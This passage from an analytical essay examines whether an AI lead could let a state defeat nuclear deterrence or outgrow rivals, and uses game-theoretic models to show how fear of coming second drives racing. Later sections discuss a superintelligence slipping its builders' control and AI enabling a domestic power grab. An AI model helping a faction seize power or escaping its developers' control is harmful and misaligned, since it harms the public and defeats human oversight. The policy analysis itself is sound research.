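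Armed forces must then learn to use the weapon. Winter-Levy points out that testing it, rewriting doctrine and changing bureaucratic systems generally take much longer than a technical breakthrough. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues more broadly that a country could win the AI race and gain no military or economic benefit if it has no theory of how the technology would produce one.

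It makes sense to ask how AI could help with the known ways of defeating nuclear retaliation. Pimpale expects AI to reach the technologies people already foresee before stranger ones, because the foreseen ones are easier. A country that wanted to dominate others would also have reason to use the first method that worked, before its rivals caught up. People sometimes foresee weapons long before anyone can build them, as H. G. Wells did when he described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Still, a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody has imagined, and no argument about known weapons can rule that out.

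Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to prevent nuclear retaliation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could destroy the enemy's entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

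Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint evidence from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that react to steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a large radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale also proposes satellites that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites find.

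A defender can spoil this search in many ways, such as jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own side can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

Submarines can become vulnerable for a while. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In 1983 a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Pimpale reports that many Americans then thought their country was nearly able to disarm the Soviet Union, but Winter-Levy thinks it never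 came close to being capable of a splendid first strike.

Russia and China carry nuclear missiles on large trucks called mobile launchers, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so AI could quickly help find the launchers. An attacker who cannot locate a launcher exactly has to bombard the whole area where it might be, and better analysis would shrink that area. Pimpale adds that both countries keep their launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck by surprise might not need to search for them.

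Many of the remedies are cheap. A defender can cover more roads with netting, build dummy trucks, and drive the real ones faster or send them out on patrol. None of this requires the best AI. The attacker also has to find almost all of the weapons, because the defender needs to save only a few. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a rival with slightly weaker AI may still have enough to defend itself.

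### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence would help an attacker whose first strike was imperfect by intercepting the missiles that survived, but current defences could not stop many. Land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China arrive in less than 30 minutes, travelling through space at about twenty times the speed of sound. The United States has only 44 interceptors to stop them, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 per cent chance of success. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an attack the size of Russia's.

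AI could improve interceptors and help them distinguish warheads from decoys. To tell them apart, it would need good data on enemy decoys, and the enemy could hide that data or distort its missile tests to mislead the AI. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city, or Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

### Attacking command systems

American nuclear forces depend on more than 150 warning, command and communication systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on such systems the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, but also the hardest to assess. AI could find weaknesses in old software and also help the defender repair them.

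Submarine communications have a physical weakness too. Only very low frequency radio waves reach far into seawater, and the land stations that send them are large and easy to hit. The United States has aircraft that can replace the stations, but they transmit with about a ninth of the power, and Pimpale thinks an attacker could jam their signal. Missile silos are harder to cut off because a government can connect them with many buried cables.

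Cutting communications may only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, and it is reportedly still active in Russia.

Delaying the defender's response could still help an attacker destroy the silos. Pimpale estimates that missiles from nearby submarines could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. But the defender's submarines at sea don't need to fire that quickly, so the attacker would still have to find them.

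### Cheaper weapons by the mid-2030s

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because the necessary equipment costs too much. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford dense networks of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices. His argument assumes AI that can do most of the intellectual work in engineering, but not superintelligence or better robots.

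As evidence, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this pays for work that AI might do. But even if all of it became free, between a third and a half of the companies' present costs would remain, so their products would be only two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible for some parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

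The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and an enemy could still build decoys for much less. At the forecast price, a rich country could therefore afford missile defence, but it would not have the overwhelming cost advantage in his example.

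Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles could make leaders more willing to strike. A warhead that lands within a few metres of a silo can be small enough to cause little fallout. He estimates such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

### Why an attacker would need to be almost certain

The countermeasures in Fearon's argument need to achieve little. For example, if a state has 600 warheads, a strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30, and one that destroys 99 per cent leaves six.

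America's 44 interceptors, with a 55 per cent chance each, would stop about 20 of the 30 warheads, so ten would get through. Against six warheads, the defenders could fire seven interceptors at each and would have a 98 per cent chance of stopping them all. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan viable. In theory, an attacker that can destroy 99 per cent of an arsenal doesn't need much better missile defences than the United States already has.

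The calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys. It also assumes that the surviving warheads are scattered evenly, but many travel together, and one submarine can carry as many as 200. If 60 of the 600 warheads were on a single submarine at sea, an attacker that missed only that submarine would leave 10 per cent of the arsenal intact.

Destroying all of an enemy's weapons is much harder than destroying almost all of them. Suppose the weapons are on 200 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

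Winter-Levy and Lalwani think no government could know that it had reached such a rate, because nobody can rehearse the attack. Testing malware on the enemy's real command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network. Some parts of the plan are easier to test. For example, a navy could secretly follow submarines and check its predictions when they returned to port. But it could not learn how the submarines would behave in a war, or which decoys the enemy had kept in reserve. One such mistake could let a whole class of weapons survive. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system enough to attack if told that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

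Some people think an attacker could strike without being certain of destroying the whole arsenal. Many academic strategists disagree, because even if a strike destroyed 90 per cent of an arsenal, the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that it is worth preparing to prevent the larger loss. How much damage a leader would accept is a political question, and the answer might change in a desperate war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have shown that a disarming strike would be a terrible gamble, but a leader might still attempt one, since some leaders have taken terrible gambles before.

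### Whether the lead would last long enough

An AI lead would be decisive only if the leader could finish its weapons before its rivals could respond. Published estimates suggest that finishing them would take much longer than the present American lead.

| | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| American lead over China in AI | 7 months (*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*) |
| Preparing a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient AI lead | 2–5 years (*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*) |
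| Building a chip factory | 2.5–6.5 years (Sytsma) |
| Building a data centre | 1.25–5.5 years (Sytsma) |

Suppose a country is seven months ahead and needs two to five years to prepare. If its rival keeps pace, the rival will have equally good AI after seven months, and another 17 to 53 months to use it before the leader is ready. The rival could build decoys and tunnels quickly, and new submarines or missiles more slowly. To win, the leader would have to widen its lead or prevent the rival from catching up.

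Pimpale expects the lead to widen. If the leader's AI is better at research, it can find an answer to each countermeasure faster than the rival can build the next one. This is plausible during an intelligence explosion, but much less so if both countries' AI improves steadily. The leader would also struggle to hide its preparations, since satellites and interceptors are visible in orbit. Pimpale suggests the leader might disguise weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. That would break the Outer Space Treaty, and one spy could expose the disguise.

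Some advantages would require no construction. Winter-Levy notes that if a country suddenly got much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects, its rivals might not know. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could create dangerous periods of this kind. But an attacker that relied on better analysis alone would have no new missile defence to stop any weapons that survived its first strike, so that strike would have to be nearly perfect. Building the defence first would take years, and its rivals would see it doing so.

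### Becoming rich enough to dominate

A country might also gain power without attacking anyone. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes argues that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring international supremacy, because the leader would still have to convert AGI into growth, influence and military strength. According to an account of the report in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power. It could speed up growth and production, increase a country's influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, create a risk of losing control of AI, and have wider political consequences. Most of these would take time to affect the balance.

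Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines a purely economic route to a decisive strategic advantage. A country that outgrew all others combined might gain such an advantage without breaking any international norms. One argument that this could happen is that growth after AGI could be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The gap between two economies would then widen even if the delay between them stayed constant. For example, one economy might double in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, while a second follows the same path one year later. After seven years the first would be twice as large as the second, and six months later it would be nearly three times as large.

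Sytsma modelled a leader and a follower that compete in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides data for improving AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads and markets fill up, which helps the follower catch up. He found that the leader can pull away for good, even without an intelligence explosion, if the feedback between technology, use and hardware is strong enough. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if the effect of use on technology, multiplied by the effect of technology on use, exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. With both effects at 0.9 and both closing rates at 0.2, the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the leader pulls away. With effects of 0.05 and 0.1 and closing rates of 0.25, they are 0.005 and about 0.06, so the follower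 catches up.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about half of the runs, the leader's income was a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. The follower caught up in about a fifth. In the rest, the gap kept widening slowly, and the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after twenty years. Extreme outcomes were more common with a longer head start, occurring in about 42 per cent of the runs with a three-month start and 60 per cent of those with a two-year start.

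These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from very wide ranges. The range for technology meant that about five-eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion from the start. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. In the model, extreme economic dominance depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens, and even with one, dominance takes about ten years on average.

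Wealth does not automatically give a country control over nuclear rivals. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters it considers vital. Winter-Levy gives the more extreme example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, ten times the gap Sytsma treats as extreme, and still have little power to coerce it.

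However, in these examples the rich country had not found a way to stop its rival's missiles. If a country had a hundred times its rival's income and spent the same share of it on interceptors as the rival spent on missiles, it could buy ten interceptors for every missile, even if an interceptor cost ten times as much as a missile. So the economic route could make the military route affordable without the cost reductions that Pimpale predicts. But the economic route would take years, which would give the follower time to respond. Sytsma finds that the follower's efforts work best while the gap is small and have little effect once an intelligence explosion is under way.

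### What a careful official could believe

In late 2026, a careful official could reasonably believe that no state has a decisive strategic advantage, and that a lead of a few months would not produce one if AI kept improving at its present pace. Such a lead could still give a state a large first-mover advantage in cyberattack, intelligence and industry. The official should be much less confident about the 2030s, because an intelligence explosion could both multiply the lead and make weapons cheaper.

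The idea shouldn't be rejected just because it requires several unlikely steps, since a single event could make all of them likely. Suppose the official thinks that turning a lead into weapons, defeating nuclear retaliation and doing so in time each have a 30 per cent chance. If the steps were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3 per cent. But suppose an intelligence explosion has a one-in-four chance of happening, and each step has a 90 per cent chance if it happens and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all three is about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument depends so much on its first step, the intelligence explosion.

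The official could also decide in advance what evidence would change this view. Worrying signs would include a lead that widens as AI takes over research, and large networks of radar satellites or space-based interceptors, which a country could hardly build unnoticed. AI projects are harder to watch. Stokes points out that chips, data centres, energy and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so they don't prove that a secret programme exists. China is investing heavily in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers think could lead to more general intelligence. An American official who compared only language models might therefore overestimate the American lead.

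## How fear of coming second favours racing

A government that doesn't know whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage still has to decide how fast to develop it. Racing means putting speed ahead of other goals, including safety, to reach very advanced AI before anyone else. If coming second might mean being permanently dominated by a rival, even a small chance that the rival is racing can make racing look like the cautious choice.

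### A game between two states

This example uses invented numbers. Two states each choose to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each scores 0. Racing lowers a state's score by 3, through spending, accidents and worse relations with other countries. A state that races alone also gains 2, so it ends up with −1. A state that holds back while the other races ends up with −10. If both race, neither gets ahead and each ends up with −3.

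| One state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Race | −1 | −3 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back should do the same, because 0 is better than −1, and a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, because −3 is better than −10. Most governments are unsure what their rival will do. If the chance that the rival races is p, holding back yields −10p on average and racing yields −1 − 2p. These are equal when p is 1/8, so the state should race if it thinks the chance is higher than that. In general, if racing lowers a state's payoff by c, being the only one to race adds G, and being left behind subtracts L, the threshold is (c − G)/(L − G).

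If the leaders come to believe in a decisive strategic advantage and put the loss from being left behind at 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1/98. They would then have to be about 99 per cent sure that their rival was not racing in secret before they held back, and spies can rarely provide that much certainty.

The governments would make the same choice if their belief were false. Suppose the true loss from coming second is 10, but both governments think it is 100, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will race. Both race, and each loses 3. If they had known the true figure, both would have held back and lost nothing.

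Belief in a decisive advantage may also raise the expected gain from winning. If G is 5, a state that races alone ends up with 2, which is better than 0. Racing is then best whatever the other state does, so both race and end up with −3, when they could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worth little because each state would gain by breaking it. When the gain is smaller than the cost, as in the table, each state would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

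The expected downside of racing can also rise, since an AI powerful enough to dominate the world might be very dangerous to its owner. If the leaders put the loss at 100 but the downside of racing at 60, they should race only if they think their rival is more than 58/98, or about 59 per cent, likely to race. This assumes that a state can escape the danger by staying out of the race, but everyone might suffer if the rival lost control of its AI.

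### Two models from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race whose dangers fall on both countries. Two identical countries choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a benefit A, while the other gets a benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both move at the same speed, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

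Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where both going slowly and both accelerating are stable because neither country would gain by changing course alone. Both countries prefer that both go slowly, but they have to coordinate to reach that outcome.

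An example with invented numbers shows how belief in a decisive advantage changes the model's result. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, so that accelerating alone is worth 2. If the shared danger is 4, a country that expects its rival to go slowly should go slowly too. If the countries then decide that winning is worth 30, accelerating alone is worth 7, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping A at 10 and lowering B to −18 would have the same effect, because only the difference between A and B affects the choice. Fear of a terrible defeat can therefore encourage racing as much as hope of a great victory. Abraham and colleagues always make B positive, which suits a country that expects to buy or copy its rival's AI, but not one that expects the winner to destroy it.

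In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however great the danger, because it will bear c either way. This conclusion assumes that a second reckless programme adds no risk to the first. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those that later work could change. If two reckless programmes are much more dangerous than one, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival races.

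They also consider a contest with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country can promise to go slowly as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. The threat works only if there is likely to be a later round in which to carry it out. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 2 and the shared danger is 1. If the countries chose only once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI, a country earns 1 if both go slowly, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it alone accelerates. With these invented numbers, their formula implies that the threat keeps both countries slow if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50 per cent, and fails if it is higher. A government that expects AGI very soon therefore has less reason to cooperate, even if it expects only a modest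 first-mover advantage.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can help countries cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model, but countries in that model can only choose how fast to go, while Root's can sabotage each other. Both RAND papers find that cooperation becomes possible when the shared dangers are large enough. Root's list of dangers includes misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, where an AI does not act as its makers intend.

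The most important omission in Abraham and colleagues' model is disagreement. The model gives both countries the same information and the same values for winning, losing and disaster. It therefore cannot represent a government that believes in a decisive advantage facing one that doesn't, or two governments that misjudge each other's beliefs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and mention evidence that the United States may care more about building the best models while China cares more about spreading them.

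Other omissions probably make racing look better than it is. A country that follows can learn from the leader's work, and may do better than the leader if copying is easy enough. Haste could also cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country down. The model shows which estimates matter, but nobody knows the true values of A, B or c.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing in detail before rejecting it. The case rests on four assumptions:

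- it is technically feasible to build AGI soon;
- a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage;
- other countries' security and prosperity depend on which state that is;
- at least one rival is racing already or will start.

If all four are true, a state that holds back depends on its rival's goodwill to survive. American advocates of racing add that a democracy would be less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse its power. They need only claim that racing is safer than losing.

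An advocate of racing can also answer those who want to slow down and make AI safe first. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not apply to stronger ones. Advanced AI could also do much of the safety research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher, as capable as a human one, to work on preventing misalignment. If safety depends mostly on having better AI, slowing down delays both the danger and the solution. It also delays the benefits, which could include cures for diseases and much faster economic growth.

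The possibility of an intelligence explosion makes waiting look even riskier. A government that puts off racing until it sees clear signs of danger may find that its rival's AI is already improving too fast to catch. A country that is well ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would, but one that is level with a determined rival may feel unable to.

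Another argument for racing is that it could shorten the period before anyone has AGI, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are or what AGI would do for them. The argument may have some merit if this ambiguity is more dangerous than the race itself, but contributors to RAND's collection of papers on the AGI race disagree about whether it is. Sarah Kreps's paper in the collection is titled "Racing Toward Clarity".

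Advocates of racing often skip parts of the argument. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates four claims: that a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States could get one soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing would still be its best policy after other countries had reacted. People usually argue about the last claim and take the rest for granted. But if the United States cannot get a decisive advantage soon, it could bear the full burden of a race and gain only a stronger negotiating position.

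The assumption that rivals are racing is also doubtful, since there is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Advocates can reply that even a small chance of this is enough to justify racing, as in the game with a threshold of 1/98. That reply is sound if the loss from coming second is that large and racing does little harm by comparison, but not if racing is itself likely to end in disaster.

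Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their objections with payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

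Even with the new numbers, a state never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further claim that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also point out that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

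### How competitors trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI affects the precautions each team takes. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s; otherwise it works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

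A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage would affect e, because a government that expects the winner to conquer it has an e close to 1, while one that expects the winner to sell it useful products has a low e.

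In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning over losing to an equally careful rival at s × e. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n if there are n teams. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, they take full precautions.

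With two teams, a μ of 1 and an e of 1, each team chooses a safety level of a half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. A team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. The leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least e, but has to cut them in proportion if the lead is smaller. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

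| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts. Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, and the race is safest when the teams know nothing. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams are careless in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

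The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so what they learn about each other can affect how they race but cannot help them stop. The result about knowledge is therefore weaker evidence against openness between rivals than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model also has only one round, and each team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, which no AI developer does.

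In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which two states can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that a close race is not always the most dangerous. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, that state will cut corners because it has no other chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little hope of winning, it doesn't gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up. A large American lead in AI might therefore drive China to take risks, rather than make AI safer, if the lead is big enough to frighten Beijing but too small to make it give up.

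Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can also increase total risk. A state that can make a powerful weapon somewhat less likely to go wrong may decide to use it, when before it would have settled for a weaker and safer one. This increase in risk is less likely between bitter enemies, because they are more willing to use dangerous versions even without the safety improvement.

### Less time for safety research

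Safety research probably does depend partly on advanced AI, but that doesn't mean racing helps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares how capable a developer's AI is with how capable an AI the developer could handle safely. Tests can show that the AI is about to exceed that safe level, but this is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer that is racing may not be able to. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race makes it less valuable.

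A race also leaves researchers less time to study each AI system before a stronger one replaces it. Advocates can reply that AI systems will do this research much faster than humans, so a month may be enough. But a government or company in a race would be tempted to assign most of these systems to making the next one more capable, though it might resist if it had a comfortable lead.

Some of the dangers have no technical solution. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still help that owner seize power, and people can still hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do. Dealing with these dangers requires laws, public debate and agreements between countries. *Against racing to AGI* argues that these processes are slow and that faster AI development cannot speed them up much.

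### Losing control of a decisive weapon

Governments have risked catastrophe before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, calculated that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues write that some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason the project went ahead, although Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

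Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive should also be very afraid of losing control of it. If a superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of every great power, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely, because the leader's AI would have to improve extremely fast to get far ahead of every rival. Methods of control that worked on one system might then fail on a far more capable one, with little time to develop replacements.

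A state might race to build a superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also regards a Chinese victory as just as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, accepting a 10 per cent risk to humanity. It should hold back if it comes to think that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence is below 10 per cent, or that its own chance of losing control is above 20 per cent.

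For this reason, Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma and describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In the version of their example that fits this definition, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. The invented game at the start had the same structure but required 87.5 per cent confidence, or about 99 per cent if the payoff for being left behind was minus 100. The confidence a state needs depends on how it weighs the danger of racing against the danger of losing.

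An advocate of racing could reply that the decisive system might not be a superintelligence that acts on its own. If AI mainly made radar satellites and interceptors cheaper, as Pimpale expects, a country could gain a military advantage without building anything capable of overthrowing it. This weakens the link between a decisive advantage and loss of control. But the cheaper weapons would still take years to build, so a country pursuing them would have less reason to rush to superintelligence.

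A government that believes a few months could decide everything will be reluctant to spend them on testing, because it could not also use that time to gain an advantage over its rivals. This weakens another argument advocates can make, that a leader would use its lead to make its AI safe. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals are unlikely to do nothing while a leader pulls far ahead, and may steal its work or attack it. Rivals will leave the leader alone only if they think they can still win, in which case the race is too close for the leader to have time to spare.

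These arguments do not apply to a government that only wants a strong AI industry. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and such a country avoids many of the dangers they describe.

### Secrecy and power at home

A government that thought its AI could give it a decisive advantage would not want foreigners to copy it. It would probably restrict what researchers could publish, watch staff closely and disconnect the most important computers from the internet. It might also bring private projects under state control. These measures have drawbacks. Talented people may refuse to work under such conditions, and concentrating the work in a few places makes it easier to attack. The measures may also fail to prevent leaks, as when the Soviet Union obtained important information from the Manhattan Project, the secret American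 programme that built the atomic bomb.

Secrecy also makes it harder for legislators and voters to find out what the government is building and to object. In RAND's exercises, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage were willing to bypass normal government procedures. Katzke and Futerman fear that a successful American project would destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. If a superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country. Those in control might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and they would find it much easier to stage a coup.

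Advocates of racing can answer that an American government with too much power might still be better than victory for a Chinese dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, if the United States remained liberal and democratic. They doubt that it would, because a superintelligence developed during a race would be built hastily and in secret.

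To seize power, a leader has always needed soldiers and officials who were willing to obey, and AI could do much of their work. American democracy survived the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had atomic bombs, which is somewhat reassuring, but a president cannot use atomic bombs to govern a city. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designers would have to settle which principles to use and who could change them. A country that held back from racing would have more time to do this, though it would still have to stop private companies from gaining too much power.

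People who oppose regulating AI often cite the race with China. Mateusz recalls that Sam Altman warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". OpenAI has made a similar argument against rules on the use of copyrighted material. These statements come from people with a commercial interest in lighter rules, and they don't show that any particular rule would make the United States lose its lead.

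It is also hard to tell how much fear of China influences what companies do, since they compete with each other too. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the AGI race. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for aligning superintelligence, and according to press reports it never gave the team all the computing power it had promised. The companies might have done these things even if China had no AI industry.

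A government that raced would have reason to oppose safety tests that delayed its own systems, but also to require stronger protection against theft and to tighten export controls. A law requiring companies to guard their models could therefore pass easily even if one requiring them to prove those models safe failed.

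## How expecting a race can bring one about

In his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that people wrongly believe is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. The depositors can then point to the failure as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived if nobody had believed it was about to fail.

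Fear of an AI race could cause one. Suppose American leaders wrongly think that China is racing to superintelligence. They spend more on AI, stop selling advanced chips to China and talk about victory. Chinese leaders, who had no such plans, conclude that the United States wants to dominate them and start a crash programme. When American spies discover the programme, American leaders take it as confirmation that China was racing all along and speed up again.

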